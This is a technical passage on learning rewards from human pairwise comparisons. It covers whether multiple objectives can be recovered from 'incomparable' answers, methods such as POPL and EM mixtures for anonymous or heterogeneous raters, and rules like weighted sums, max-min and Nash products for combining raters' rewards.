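The proof uses the line of differences (x, −x), where x runs from very negative to very positive. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers, so its probability is above ¼ and its loss levels off at a finite value. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability p everywhere on the line. At the centre, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is below ½.

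The probability of "equal" has to fall from above p at the centre to below p at both ends. With a convex loss, it can do so only by falling to zero. At each end the two preferences then share the remaining 1 − p, and since each is less likely than "incomparable", neither can fall to zero. By the same argument as before, their probabilities must be flat too. Since the other three probabilities are flat, the probability of "equal" must also be flat, and because it is zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that "equal" be the most likely answer at the centre.

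In practice, training may stop at a false minimum. Drago and colleagues bound how far the learned answer probabilities can then be from the true ones. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of answers. Another part doesn't shrink with more answers and is proportional to how often the rater says "incomparable". So "incomparable" answers, which show where objectives conflict, also make the reward harder to fit.

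With two objectives, the learner can make the loss convex by assuming, for each "incomparable" answer, which objective favours the first trajectory. It then solves the problem for every consistent set of assumptions and keeps the best solution. For a fixed number of features, the number of these sets grows only polynomially with the number of answers. Finding an efficient method for three objectives is an open problem.

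### Relabelling two objectives and rotating three

The model depends on the differences only through their total and their spread, so any change to the objectives that preserves both cannot be detected, even with perfect training and unlimited answers.

With two objectives, a total of −2 and a spread of 7.07 could come from (4, −6) or (−6, 4), so these values don't determine which objective is speed. However, the order must be consistent across pairs of routes because the differences have to add up. Route A differs from C by (4, −6), C differs from B by (6, −4), and A differs from B by (10, −10). Swapping only the first difference would make the sum (0, 0), which doesn't match the difference between A and B in either order. The objectives must therefore be swapped for every pair or for none, and a person who watches a few clips can easily see which component rewards speed.

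The scale of the conflict is a more serious problem, because only the product of γ and the spread affects the answers. If the true γ is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1, it will halve each difference's deviations from the mean. A true difference of (4, −6) has a mean of −1 and deviations of 5 and −5, so the learned difference is (1.5, −3.5). Every answer has the same probability under the learned values as under the true ones.

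The objectives are much harder to recover when there are three. Suppose one route is 6 points faster than another and equal on safety and cost, a difference of (6, 0, 0). The total is 6 and the spread is 4.90. A difference of (−2, 4, 4) has the same total and spread. With γ = 0.5, the rater therefore prefers the first route 58% of the time and says "incomparable" 34% of the time in both cases, even though the first route dominates in one case and is slower but safer and cheaper in the other.

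The learner can make this change by subtracting each score from twice the route's mean score, for every route. With two objectives, this swaps the scores. With three, it rotates them by half a turn around the line on which all three are equal, and rotating them by any other angle would also leave every answer unchanged. The learned components may therefore be mixtures of speed, safety and cost, and inspecting clips won't necessarily show what each one stands for.

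This result assumes that each objective is a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, such as travel time or the number of sudden stops, and that only the weights are unknown. With k features, the comparisons must also include at least k(k + 1)/2 different feature differences, which is 55 for 10 features and 5,050 for 100. These conditions apply even when the rater follows the model and gives unlimited answers, and recovery can only be harder otherwise. The paper's experiment uses an illustrative grid world, a small simulated environment, with two and three objectives. It demonstrates the ambiguity but doesn't show how people would use an "incomparable" button.

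### What survives for the Pareto front

None of these changes alters the sum of the objectives, so the policy that is best when all objectives count equally is always recoverable. Whether the best policy under other weights is recoverable depends on the number of objectives and the assumed value of γ.

With two objectives and the correct γ, the learner finds every policy that is best under some weighted sum. If the assumed γ is too high, the learner may miss some of these policies, though each one it finds is still best under some true weights. For example, doubling γ turns the reckless route into (7, −1) and route A into (7.5, 2.5), so A appears to dominate it. Even a learned weight of 1 on speed corresponds to a true weight of only 0.75, and the reckless route is best only when the true weight is above 0.83. This narrows the range of trade-offs, as happens in LEMUR when no rater has extreme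 priorities.

Underestimating γ is more dangerous. If the learner uses 0.25 instead of 0.5, it doubles the deviations, and a learned weight of 1 on speed corresponds to true weights of 1.5 on speed and −0.5 on safety. The agent would then earn reward for being dangerous, and would prefer a route scoring (10, −3) to route A. Drago and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a value at least as high as the rater's true γ, if the developer knows an upper limit for it.

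With three objectives, and γ not set too low, a policy is certain to be on the Pareto front only if its learned weights are fairly close to equal. Weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) are close enough, but (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) are not. This safe region covers about 60% of all possible weightings. Outside it, a rotation can turn a positive learned weight into a negative true one. In the half-turn example, putting all the weight on the first component corresponds to true weights of (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔), so the agent would accept losses on the other two objectives to be slower.

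The theorem for three objectives still limits the damage, since it implies that no other policy can beat the chosen one on every objective by more than a quarter of the widest objective's range. For four or more objectives, the safe region around equal weights gets smaller, and there is no guarantee outside it. Drago and colleagues conjecture that four possible answers are too few to identify many objectives.

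A planner can still choose from an unlabelled set of policies by looking at the routes they produce. But a request such as "put 70% of the weight on safety" has no reliable meaning unless the developer knows what each reward component represents.

### When raters take the place of objectives

Drago and colleagues note a parallel with groups of raters. If each component is one person's utility, one option dominates another when everyone at least weakly prefers it, and a conflict between objectives is a split vote. An unnamed group could then answer "first" if all its members prefer the first option and "split" if they disagree.

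The parallel works well for two raters who vote independently according to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. Suppose their utility differences for A against C are 2 and −4. Both choose A with probability 0.016, both choose C with probability 0.117, and they split the rest of the time. The logarithm of 0.016 / 0.117 is about −2, the sum of the two differences, so we can recover the total from the group's answers, as we could from a single rater's. The frequency of splits gives a second equation, and together the two equations determine both differences up to a swap. The scale of the conflict is unambiguous here because the votes involve no unknown γ.

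It is less exact for three raters. The differences (6, 0, 0) and (−2, 4, 4) were indistinguishable under the multi-objective model, but three independent raters would all choose the first option 25% of the time with the first set of differences and 11% with the second. The rotations arise because the model uses the spread of the differences to predict "incomparable", and real votes may not follow that formula. The theorem therefore does not rule out separating three people's preferences.

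The problem also largely disappears when the developer records who gave each answer. Each rater's comparisons then determine that rater's utilities, apart from an added constant, even without an "incomparable" button. They still don't determine how each rater's utility breaks down into speed and safety.

The extra answers could help with that breakdown too. Suppose both raters followed the multi-objective model and the learner knew each one's γ. The learner would recover route A as (8, 0) and route C as (4.8, 1.2) from rater 1's answers, and as (2, 0) and (1.2, 4.8) from rater 2's. Once it had matched the components across raters, it could see that both care about the same two things in different proportions. This would resolve the ambiguity in the first table, apart from the names and units of the objectives. However, raters with firm priorities may just pick a winner, and their answers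 would then again reveal only one weighted sum per rater.

### An earlier claim to recover the objectives

Cherukuri and Lala (2025) make a stronger claim in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, which presents a method for inferring hidden vector rewards from two-way comparisons, with guarantees on how many comparisons it needs. They assume that the rater combines d objectives with unknown weights w and follows the Bradley-Terry model. Their main theorem states that a number of comparisons proportional to d/ε² is enough to estimate w with an error of about ε, provided that the differences between trajectories cover every direction.

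The theorem is about learning a rater's profile when the objectives are already known, and doesn't show that the objectives can be recovered. Its proof treats the difference in vector return between two trajectories as a known input to a logistic regression, so the only unknown is w. The algorithm also takes the vector reward as an input when it trains policies. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the linear algebra, which implies that one rater with fixed weights reveals only one weighted sum of the objectives.

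The proof also doesn't support the stated number of comparisons. As written, it requires a number proportional to d/ε⁴, so halving the error would take sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. This gap can probably be fixed, because the better rate is standard for logistic regression.

A deeper problem with the claim to recover the Pareto front is that it can fail when one rater with one profile gives all the answers. Cherukuri and Lala fit w on different subsets of the answers, combine the estimates into a *cone*, a range of plausible weightings, and draw weights from it to train policies. With only one profile, the estimates differ only because of sampling error, so the cone shrinks towards a single line as more data is added. For rater 1 it would close in on (0.8, 0.2), and the algorithm would find route A but not B or C. The formal definition of success allows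 this because it requires every estimated weighting to be close to a true one but doesn't require the estimates to cover the whole true range.

The experiments fit this reading. In a simulated thermostat with three temperatures, the true weights were 0.3 for saving energy and 0.7 for comfort, and the method's average estimates were 0.23 and 0.77. In a comparison over ten runs, its error in the weights was 0.136, against 0.139 for an ordinary logistic regression that fitted a single set of weights. The outcomes of its policies had a spread of 0.33, compared with 4.50 for policies trained on random weights without any comparisons. If the vector reward is available, a developer can map the trade-offs without asking raters anything.

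Estimating a profile is still useful. If a developer can measure speed and safety directly, rater 1's answers about two pairs of routes are enough. The utility difference is 2 between A and C and −4 between B and C, so the weights a on speed and b on safety satisfy

4a − 6b = 2

−6a + 4b = −4

The solution is a = 0.8 and b = 0.2. A developer could estimate the profiles for LEMUR this way instead of asking people to put numbers on their priorities.

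## What can be done when nobody knows which rater gave which answer?

Learning a separate reward for each rater requires knowing who gave each answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* that developers typically collect comparisons without keeping rater identifiers, so a learner has to treat every answer as if it came from a different person. Some datasets keep the identifiers but have too few answers from each rater to fit individual rewards. A developer can group raters by age or nationality instead, but Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

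Some methods don't need rater identities. They look for a set of rewards, each fitting a subset of answers that are compatible with one another. Other methods sort raters into groups without group labels, but they still need to know which answers came from the same person.

### Filtering candidates one answer at a time

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) developed Pareto Optimal Preference Learning (POPL), a method for fully anonymous answers. POPL treats every answer as a separate objective. A candidate reward *passes* an answer if it gives the preferred option the higher total reward. One candidate dominates another if it passes every answer the other passes and at least one more.

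POPL chooses among candidates by *lexicase selection*, a technique from evolutionary computing:

1. Put all the answers in a random order.
2. Take the next answer and discard every remaining candidate that fails it. If they all fail it, skip the answer and keep them all.
3. Stop when one candidate is left. If the answers run out first, pick one of the remaining candidates at random.

Suppose the data contain two answers from each delivery rater, without names. Rater 1 said "A over C" and "C over B", and rater 2 said "C over A" and "B over C". There are four candidates:

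| Candidate | Ranking | Answers it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B | A over C, C over B |
| 2 | B, C, A | C over A, B over C |
| 3 | C, A, B | C over A, C over B |
| 4 | B, A, C | A over C, B over C |

Suppose the random order is "C over A", "A over C", "B over C", "C over B". The first answer removes candidates 1 and 4. Both remaining candidates fail "A over C", so the algorithm skips it. "B over C" then removes candidate 3, and candidate 2 wins.

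POPL copies the winner into a new population, reshuffles the answers and selects again until the new population is full. It then adds random noise to every candidate's parameters and starts another round. The same procedure can select policies directly, in which case a policy passes an answer if it gives the actions in the preferred segment a higher probability than those in the other segment.

In the example, whichever of "A over C" and "C over A" comes first determines how A and C are ranked, and the same applies to B and C. Each candidate therefore wins in a quarter of the possible orders. Candidates 1 and 2 are the raters' own rankings, but candidates 3 and 4 combine one answer from each rater and match neither rater's ranking.

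### What the theorem guarantees

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that, in a noiseless setting, each group's best policy is Pareto-optimal with respect to everyone's answers, where a group is a set of raters who rank all the segments identically. In their proof, the group's best policy passes all the group's own answers and fails only those that conflict with the group's values. A policy that dominated it would also pass all the group's answers and would therefore be the group's best policy instead, which is a contradiction.

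The last step doesn't follow if the groups have answered different questions. Suppose the data contain only rater 1's "A over C" and rater 2's "B over C". Candidate 4 passes both answers, while each rater's own ranking passes only one. Candidate 4 therefore dominates both true rankings, even though it puts C last and both raters put C second. The theorem holds if every group has answered every question, because any policy that passes an answer that a group's own ranking fails must then fail that group's answer to the same question.

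Even then, the theorem doesn't imply that every Pareto-optimal candidate matches a real group. If the data contain both answers to every disputed pair, any ranking that agrees with the unanimous answers is Pareto-optimal. Pareto optimality therefore rules out a candidate that ranks D above C, but not candidates 3 and 4.

Restricting the form of the reward can rule out some of the imaginary raters. If every candidate must be a weighted sum of speed and safety with nonnegative weights, candidate 4 is impossible, because no such weights put C below both A and B. Candidate 3 is still possible for a rater whose weight on speed is between 0.5 and 0.6.

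### Keeping a group's utilities together

Distributional preference learning also works without rater identities. It learns a separate distribution of scores for each option, which is adequate for judging the risk of a single chatbot response. In a control task, however, the agent passes through many states, and separate distributions don't capture how the same person's opinions of those states are related.

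Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues illustrate the problem with three states and two groups. These utilities fit their example:

| State | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 1 |

Suppose states X and Y each give group 1 a utility of 1 and group 2 a utility of 0, and state Z does the reverse. A trajectory through X and Y gives group 1 a total of 2 and group 2 nothing, while a trajectory through Y and Z gives each group a total of 1. If the groups are equally large, all three states have the same distribution of utilities, 0 or 1 with equal probability, so a model that stores only these distributions can't distinguish the unfair trajectory from the fair one. POPL stores a complete reward function for each candidate, so it can represent the difference, provided that the search combines the right utilities in each candidate.

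### How well POPL worked

In the simplest experiment, each option was a number *a* and there were no states or actions. All raters valued options below 0.8 at *a*. Half valued higher options at 2*a*, and the other half valued them at zero. POPL found a suitable reward for each half. Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (B-REx) samples many rewards according to how well they fit the pooled answers under the Bradley-Terry model. It found a suitable reward only for the half that liked the higher options.

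The researchers picked a reward for each group using extra answers that all came from that group, equal to 2% of the training set. Although training doesn't require knowing who gave which answer, personalisation still requires several answers known to come from the same person or group.

The second experiment used Minigrid, a set of small grid worlds. An agent had to reach a goal through one of two doors, and the two groups of scripted raters preferred different doors. POPL found policies for both groups, while the baseline, Multi-CPL, found policies for only one. Multi-CPL first trains a policy to imitate example runs, then retrains the network's last layer many times on the comparisons to produce a set of policies.

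In the third experiment, on robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, one group wanted the task finished quickly and the other wanted slow joint movements. Each group's reward penalised its own concern a hundred times as heavily as the other group's. Over ten random seeds, POPL's best policy for each group and its best compromise tended to score higher than Multi-CPL's. But Multi-CPL is a weak baseline, because all its policies train on the same pooled answers and there's little reason to expect them to cover both groups. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues didn't compare POPL with the main alternative, a mixture of rewards.

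The last experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. POPL started from an ordinary pooled reward model based on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model and changed only its last layer. It ran 100 rounds with 1,000 candidates and kept 100 rewards. For POPL and B-REx, cautious scoring takes the tenth percentile across the set of rewards instead of the mean.

| Method | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
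|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| B-REx | 28.3% | 67.5% |
| B-REx, cautious | 27.8% | 50.4% |
| Distributional, grid version | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, grid version, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |
| POPL | 17.6% | 66.1% |
| POPL, cautious | 15.0% | 65.7% |

POPL had the lowest error on harmful responses without cautious scoring, and the search took less than an hour on one graphics processor. However, the 17.6% comes from averaging 100 rewards, which is another way of pooling, so it doesn't show that POPL found separate rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

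### Different groups behind the same answers

Without further assumptions, no method can recover the true groups from anonymous answers. Suppose half the raters rank the routes A, C, B and the other half rank them B, C, A. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50–50. The same happens if half the raters rank them C, A, B and the other half B, A, C. Route C is everyone's second choice in the first population, but in the second it is the favourite of half the raters and the last choice of the rest. Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot distinguish the two populations.

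Halpern and colleagues accept this limit and aim for *pairwise calibration*. They learn a small set of weighted rewards such that, for each pair of options, the total weight of the rewards that score one option higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to C, rewards with about 60% of the weight should score A higher. They prove that a number of rewards proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average squared error of ε. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so their practical algorithm adds one reward at a time, each trained on the remaining error. The resulting sets had a lower calibration error than the best possible single reward. The training data must include answers from several raters for each pair, since one answer isn't enough to estimate a share.

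Calibration doesn't solve the problem with route C, because either population's rankings would be perfectly calibrated. Stronger assumptions sometimes solve it. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that mixtures of Bradley-Terry groups are not identifiable in general, but that two groups almost always are if every pair among at least five options has been compared. Counting the unknowns makes five a plausible minimum. Five options give ten pairs for nine unknowns, which are four reward differences per group plus the groups' relative size. Four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns. This approach assumes that there are exactly two groups and that their members make mistakes just as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

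### Sorting raters into groups

A *mixture model* assumes that raters belong to a fixed number of groups, each with its own reward, and that nobody knows which rater belongs to which group. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) fits the groups and rewards together by alternating between two steps. In the version used here, it assigns each rater to the group whose current reward best explains all that rater's answers, then retrains each group's reward on its raters' answers.

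Suppose the two current rewards match the delivery raters' utilities, and a new rater chooses A over C and C over B. Under rater 1's reward, these answers have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, with a product of 0.86. Under rater 2's reward, the product is 0.002, so the algorithm assigns the new rater to rater 1's group. It can multiply the probabilities only because the answers are labeled as coming from the same person.

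Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied this procedure to language models in *MaxMin-RLHF*. GPT-4 simulated 60 raters, split evenly between two groups with different instructions about which responses to prefer. After four rounds of EM, the procedure had assigned every rater to the correct group. The researchers then trained one policy to favour whichever group was worse off.

They also measured how well a single pooled reward predicts a minority's preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, it predicted the second group's preferences correctly 70% of the time. This fell to 49% when the first group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large.

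Later work has built on this idea. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes EM-style methods that infer hidden types of rater while training a policy for each type directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) also covers calibrated sets of rewards, personal rewards built from shared components, and methods that cluster raters by demographics or by their answers.

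### A simulation with very clean groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested a simpler way to find groups. They simulated 60 raters who made 971 comparisons of chatbot responses to 20 prompts. The raters formed three groups of 20:

| Preferred response | Length in words | Answers consistent with the group |
|---|---|---|
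| Concise | 20–35 | 85% |
| Technical or formal | 40–60 | 80% |
| Detailed | 60–90 | 85% |

Each rater belonged to exactly one group, and the preferred lengths barely overlapped. Real raters are unlikely to divide so neatly.

For each rater, the researchers averaged numerical representations of the responses that the rater had preferred and added a measure of the responses' length. They then clustered the raters with K-means and trained a separate reward for each cluster. Although length was both an input and the main difference between the true groups, the clusters matched those groups only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443 (1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one).

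The separate rewards still predicted 67.9% of held-out answers correctly, compared with 46.9% for a pooled reward. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. With about 240 held-out answers, 46.9% is close enough to 50% that the pooled reward may have learned nothing useful, which makes it an easy baseline to beat.

All three groups in the simulation were the same size, although Gopinadh and colleagues call one the "majority" and interpret the result as that group dominating two minorities. The simulation shows that pooling can fail when equally large groups conflict, but it does not show what happens to a group with few members.

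### Mistakes, small minorities and unknown groups

Lexicase selection is especially vulnerable to mistakes because a wrong answer near the start of the random order can eliminate a good candidate. If each answer halves the pool, about ten answers reduce 1,000 candidates to one. With a 10% error rate, there is a 65% chance that at least one of those ten is wrong. Repeating the selection with new random orders helps, since candidates that pass more answers tend to win more often. POPL also did reasonably well on Anthropic's data, which presumably contain real people's mistakes, but its developers didn't test how performance changes with the error rate.

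A mixture can average out mistakes if each rater gives enough answers. Suppose the two groups disagree on every question, and each rater follows their own group's preference 80% of the time. Even if the algorithm knows both groups' rewards, it will put a rater in the wrong group 20% of the time after one answer, 10% after three, and 0.4% after 15. The raters in the simulation by Gopinadh and colleagues judged 15 to 18 prompts each, so its moderate clustering is probably due more to K-means and the text representations than to a shortage of answers. They didn't try EM, which might have done better.

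Small minorities are difficult for both approaches. Suppose 10% of the answers to each disputed question about A, B and C come from people like rater 2. Under lexicase selection with the four candidates above, the minority's ranking wins only when the first answer to each disputed question comes from the minority, which happens 1% of the time. The majority's ranking wins 81% of the time, and the rankings of the two imaginary raters, candidates 3 and 4, win 9% each. Without those two candidates, the first answer to either disputed question would decide the winner, and the minority's ranking would win 10% of the time. A small minority therefore does better when the form of the reward rules out most imaginary raters.

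If the minority were one in eleven, a group of 60 raters would include only five or six of them, so EM would have little data for learning their reward. EM might also fit the answers better by using its second reward to split the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues varied the group sizes when they tested the pooled reward, but used equal groups when they tested group discovery. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report no experiment with a small minority.

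A mixture also requires choosing the number of groups in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues gave EM the correct number, two. With too few groups, people who disagree must share a reward, and with too many, each reward has less data. Gopinadh and colleagues tried between two and six clusters and chose three, which gave the most distinct clusters, though even these were poorly separated. POPL avoids this choice, but it returns a large set of candidates without identifying which ones represent real people.

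### One answer per rater or two

Many of these difficulties come from having only one answer per rater, or from not knowing which answers came from the same rater. Suppose each rater compares A with C and B with C, and the developer records each rater's two answers as a pair. The table shows how often each pair of answers would occur in the two populations described earlier, and in a third where everyone is indifferent and picks at random.

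| Population | A over C, C over B | A over C, B over C | C over A, C over B | C over A, B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half A, C, B and half B, C, A | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Half C, A, B and half B, A, C | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Everyone indifferent | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In all three cases, the answers to each question split 50–50 when the questions are taken separately. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the same ambiguity, where a split could come from lasting differences among raters or from raters who are indifferent but have to choose.

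Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that each rater's utility is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can ask for any comparison. One comparison per rater is enough to find the option with the highest average utility, but not to determine how unequally an option treats people. Two comparisons per rater reveal the entire distribution of rater types. A single comparison can also be enough if raters say whether their preference is strong.

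The claim about average utility depends on an assumption by Ge and colleagues, who scale every rater's list of weights to the same length. This fixes how strong each person's preferences can be. Without that restriction, the strengths remain unknown, and so does the average. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) states that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, but it does not impose the restriction, so the two results are compatible.

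Other kinds of feedback can also reveal more than a single choice between two options. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one result shows that asking people to pick the best of three options identifies almost everything about the population, under suitable assumptions, and the time a rater takes to answer can help show how strong a preference is.

For a new dataset, the simplest precaution is to ask every rater at least two questions and store the same arbitrary number with all of that rater's answers. Barreto and colleagues need this record for their reward features and consider it a small requirement, because the number doesn't have to reveal who the rater is. Two answers per rater are enough for Ge and colleagues' result about the population, but assigning an individual rater to a group will usually take more.

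## How should the raters' rewards be combined when only one policy can be deployed?

Once a developer has a reward for each rater, or for each group of raters, it is easy to work out what any policy is worth to everyone. Choosing a policy is harder when all the raters must share one robot. Suppose training has produced three candidates, P, Q and R, with these utilities for two raters:

| Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
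|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Q | 8 | 4 | 12 | 32 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

No policy dominates another, so the choice depends on the formula used to combine the raters' rewards. P has the highest sum, Q has the highest product, and R has the highest minimum.

### The main rules

The *weighted sum* maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂, here with equal weights. One argument for it is that someone equally likely to be either rater would expect 6.5 points from P, 6 from Q and 5 from R, and so would choose P. It is also the easiest rule to train on. But P is worth almost nothing to rater 2, who gets no share of rater 1's gain.

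*Max-min* maximises the smallest utility, min(u₁, u₂). Chakraborty and colleagues used it for their two groups of chatbot raters. It protects a small group as firmly as a large one, but only the utility of the worst-off affects the choice. It would rank a policy worth 4.1 to both raters above Q, even though switching from Q would lower rater 1's utility by 3.9 points and raise rater 2's by only 0.1.

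The *product* u₁ × u₂ comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining. It compares proportional gains and losses. Moving from Q to P raises rater 1's utility by half but cuts rater 2's by three quarters, so the product falls. The rule needs positive utilities because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

These three rules belong to one family, the weighted power means, which Xiong and Singh use to combine objectives:

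U = (α₁u₁ᵖ + … + αₘuₘᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The weights α add up to 1. The rule is the weighted sum when p = 1, approaches a weighted product as p approaches 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. With equal weights, it selects P when p is above about 0.8, R when p is below about −2.2, and Q in between. A developer can therefore adjust p to control how strongly the rule favours the worse-off, instead of choosing among three fixed formulas.

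*Voting* uses only each rater's ranking of the policies. Rater 1 ranks them P, Q, R and rater 2 ranks them R, Q, P, so their votes tie on every pair. If two thirds of a larger group ranked the policies as rater 1 does, a majority vote would pick P. Voting doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, but it gives a rater who stands to lose 11 points no more say than one who stands to lose 1.

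Coyne notes that people often accept majority rule even when they lose, particularly if they vote on many issues and expect to win some of them. This defence of majority rule applies when raters have real authority over the system. It is weaker when a delivery robot always makes the same trade-off between speed and safety, because the same people are in the minority on every delivery.

### The scale and the zero point

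The table treats a point of utility as the same size for both raters, but comparisons don't establish this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who prefers R to Q by 1 point picks R 73% of the time. If rater 2 picked R 98% of the time, the learned gap would be 4 points. Rater 2 might care more than we thought, or might just answer more carefully. The learning algorithm can't tell which, and in both cases rater 2's learned utilities are four times as large:

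| Policy | Rater 1 | Rater 2, times four | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 12 | 4 | 16 | 48 | 4 |
| Q | 8 | 16 | 24 | 128 | 8 |
| R | 5 | 20 | 25 | 100 | 5 |

The sum now picks R, rater 2's favourite, instead of P, rater 2's last choice. Max-min now picks Q instead of R. The product still picks Q, because multiplying one rater's utilities by four multiplies every policy's product by four.

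Summing the raters' rewards is more problematic when the raters are perfectly consistent. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) points out that if everyone always gives the same answer for a pair, no finite reward gap minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, so the learned gap keeps growing until regularisation or the end of training stops it. A rater's influence on the sum could therefore depend on how long the developer trained that rater's reward model.

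Comparisons also don't determine the zero point of each rater's utilities, and the product depends on it. If we add 10 to all of rater 1's original utilities, the products become 22, 72 and 75, so R wins. Adding 10 to rater 2's utilities instead gives 132, 112 and 75, so P wins. Max-min has the same weakness and would also pick P in the second case. The ranking by sum doesn't change, since every policy gains the same 10 points.

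Even summing the raters' rewards can go wrong when episodes vary in length. Raters usually compare clips of equal length, so adding 1 to the reward at every step doesn't change which clip they are predicted to prefer. But it adds 100 more points to a 300-step delivery than to a 200-step one, which could make the agent take longer than necessary. The developer has to set this per-step constant using something other than the comparisons before training a policy with any of these rules.

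Bargaining theory sets the zero point at what each person would get if no agreement were reached. For the robot, this could be the service each person gets from the existing couriers. Xiong and Singh similarly assume in their theory a known baseline policy that earns the same constant on every objective, which makes the numbers comparable by assumption. If each component were one person's reward, this would treat everyone as equally well off under the baseline, and a rater badly served by the existing couriers might disagree.

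Another common remedy is to *normalise* each rater's utilities so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. The original utilities then become (1, 0) for P, (0.43, 0.75) for Q and (0, 1) for R. All three rules now pick Q, whatever scale or zero point the original rewards had.

However, normalisation assumes that the difference between the best and worst policies matters equally to every rater. A rater who barely cares gets the same influence as one who fears being run over. The result also depends on which policies are compared. Suppose the developer adds a policy S, worth 5 to rater 1 and −15 to rater 2. Rater 2's scores for P, Q and R become 0.8, 0.95 and 1, because the differences between them are small compared with the gap between them and S. All three rules now pick P, although S was never a serious candidate and neither rater changed their mind about P, Q or R.

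Dividing by the standard deviation, or scaling every rater's weights to the same length, as Ge and colleagues do, relies on a similar assumption about how strongly people can feel. A developer could ask for more information, such as how many minutes each rater would wait to avoid a near miss. The answers would then share a unit, but a minute doesn't matter equally to everyone either.

### What Arrow's theorem does and doesn't prove

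Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, published in 1950, is about rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. It states that no such rule can satisfy all of these conditions for every possible set of rankings:

- the group ranking is transitive, so if it puts P above Q and Q above R, it puts P above R
- if everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too
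- no single person always decides the result
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two

The last condition is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which the normalised utilities violated when S changed the choice between P and Q.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites Arrow's theorem as a reason to think that no method of combining preferences is neutral, but acknowledges that the theorem doesn't apply directly to reward learning. Arrow considered rankings, while reward models fit numbers to the probabilities of answers. A plain sum of utilities meets all four conditions if one person's points are comparable with another's. The theorem therefore shows that rankings alone don't contain enough information to meet all four conditions, not that a fair combination is impossible.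 The problem of scale shows how hard it is to get the missing information from comparisons.

Reward learning on pooled answers also violates some conditions, because it ranks options by Borda count. It can rank another option above a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In the earlier example, route A was the Condorcet winner with a 60% majority, but the pooled reward ranked C first once D was added.

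Halpern and colleagues describe a closely related problem with near-duplicates. D works like a slightly worse copy of C, and adding more such copies would favour C further. A language model can produce many paraphrases of one answer, so the learned ranking partly reflects how often the model gave that answer.

C has the higher mean utility, so the Condorcet winner isn't obviously the better choice here. A developer has to decide whether majority support or mean utility matters more before treating the violation as a fault.

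### Losses that imitate other voting rules

A developer who does want majority rule can get it by changing the labels or the loss. Halpern and colleagues note that many projects replace the answers to each question with the majority answer before training. This approximates the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win. An and colleagues keep the individual answers and propose new loss functions instead. Their version for the Copeland rule is

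L = −y tanh[ β (σ(Δ/τ) − ½) ] + (λ/2)Δ²

Here Δ is the gap in learned reward between the two options, y is 1 if the rater preferred the first option and −1 otherwise, and σ is the logistic function. The first term levels off as the gap grows, so widening the gap on a pair the reward model already ranks correctly does little to improve the training objective. The settings β and τ control how quickly the first term levels off, and the term with λ keeps the gap finite.

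A second loss, σ(−yΔ/τ), approximates the *Kemeny rule*, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual answers. The loss is close to 0 when the reward agrees with an answer and close to 1 when it doesn't, so its sum over all answers is roughly the number of contradictions.

The theory only partly supports the names. For a single pair, An and colleagues prove that the Copeland loss favours the option the majority prefers. Their second theorem connects the loss to a count of wins, but it counts wins according to the learned reward rather than the raters, so any reward satisfies it. When the first term becomes a sharp step and λ goes to zero, the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers has the lowest average loss over all pairs, so the loss becomes another version of the Kemeny rule. The Copeland and Kemeny rules choose the same winner when one option beats all the others,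 but they can disagree when there is a cycle.

An and colleagues also limit their claims to what the losses would select at their optimum, not whether training will reach it. Losses that level off can be hard to train with, because a pair the model ranks badly wrong may produce almost no gradient. As Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward can also meet a condition without producing a policy that meets it. Strong optimisation can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in behaviour.

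### When no single reward fits

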